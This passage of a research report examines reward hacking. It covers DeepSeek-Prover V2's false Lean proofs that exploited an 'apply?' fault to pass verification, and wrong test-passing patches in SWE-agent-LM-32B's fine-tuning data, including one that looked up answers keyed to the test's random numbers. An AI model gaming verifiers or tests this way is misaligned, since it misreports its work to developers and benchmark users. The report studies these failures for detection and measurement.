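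Rute (2025) explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* that recompiling the proofs would have produced no error. A separate checking tool that many users regard as the gold standard would also have missed the fault if used alone, because there was no recorded theorem for it to examine. A simple command that lists a theorem's assumptions would have reported that the theorem didn't exist.

Participants in Jiang's thread confirmed that three proofs were false, two from the small model on PutnamBench and one in the validation half of MiniF2F, a set of competition problems. They later reported that DeepSeek had revised its paper to acknowledge that several of the small model's PutnamBench passes relied on the fault. The thread doesn't establish how many of the 13 were false.

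The large model's score also fell, from 49 to 47, because two of the problems had mistakes in their Lean statements that made them much too easy. All 49 proofs passed when the benchmark's maintainer ran them through a stricter checker. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives the corrected score of 47 in its copy of the leaderboard. Someone who saw only the two totals might have attributed the drop to the "apply?" fault.

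### Missing checkpoints

Researchers can see from a finished model's answers how much of its score depends on the grader, as with GPT-5-nano, but they can seldom tell why the model writes such answers. To find out, they would need its answers to the same problems from before and after training, along with the grader that supplied the reward.

The DeepSeek case comes closer than most to showing that training reinforced an exploit. The developer of the previous prover had never seen "apply?" in that prover's proofs, which suggests that something in the new training encouraged the command. But the small model first learned from attempts that the large model made during reinforcement learning, so it could have picked up the trick by imitation before its own reinforcement learning began. Only one of the 439 MiniF2F proofs that DeepSeek published used the command. Rute remarked in the thread that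 this was surprisingly rare for a trick that seemed able to prove anything. Without the small model's proofs from each stage of training, outsiders can't tell when it learned the trick or how strongly training reinforced it.

Wrong answers that pass the verifier may also predate reinforcement learning, as many of the buggy programs in Zhang's study did, so finding one in a released model's output is weak evidence about how that model was trained.

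The public fine-tuning data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, consists of 5,016 recorded attempts at software tasks, all selected because they passed the tests. Rajan compared the behaviour of 873 of the resulting patches with that of the reference fixes. In 169 cases (19.4%), the patch behaved differently on something the bug report describes. A language model judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) to be wrong, including one that checked for the random numbers the test would generate and looked up the expected answers in a table.

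The model was therefore trained on some wrong code that had passed the tests, but Rajan makes no claim about what it learned from that code. A later search raised the number of known wrong fixes in the collection to 324. One could test whether they made a difference by fine-tuning the same starting model without them and comparing the two models on tests that reject such code.
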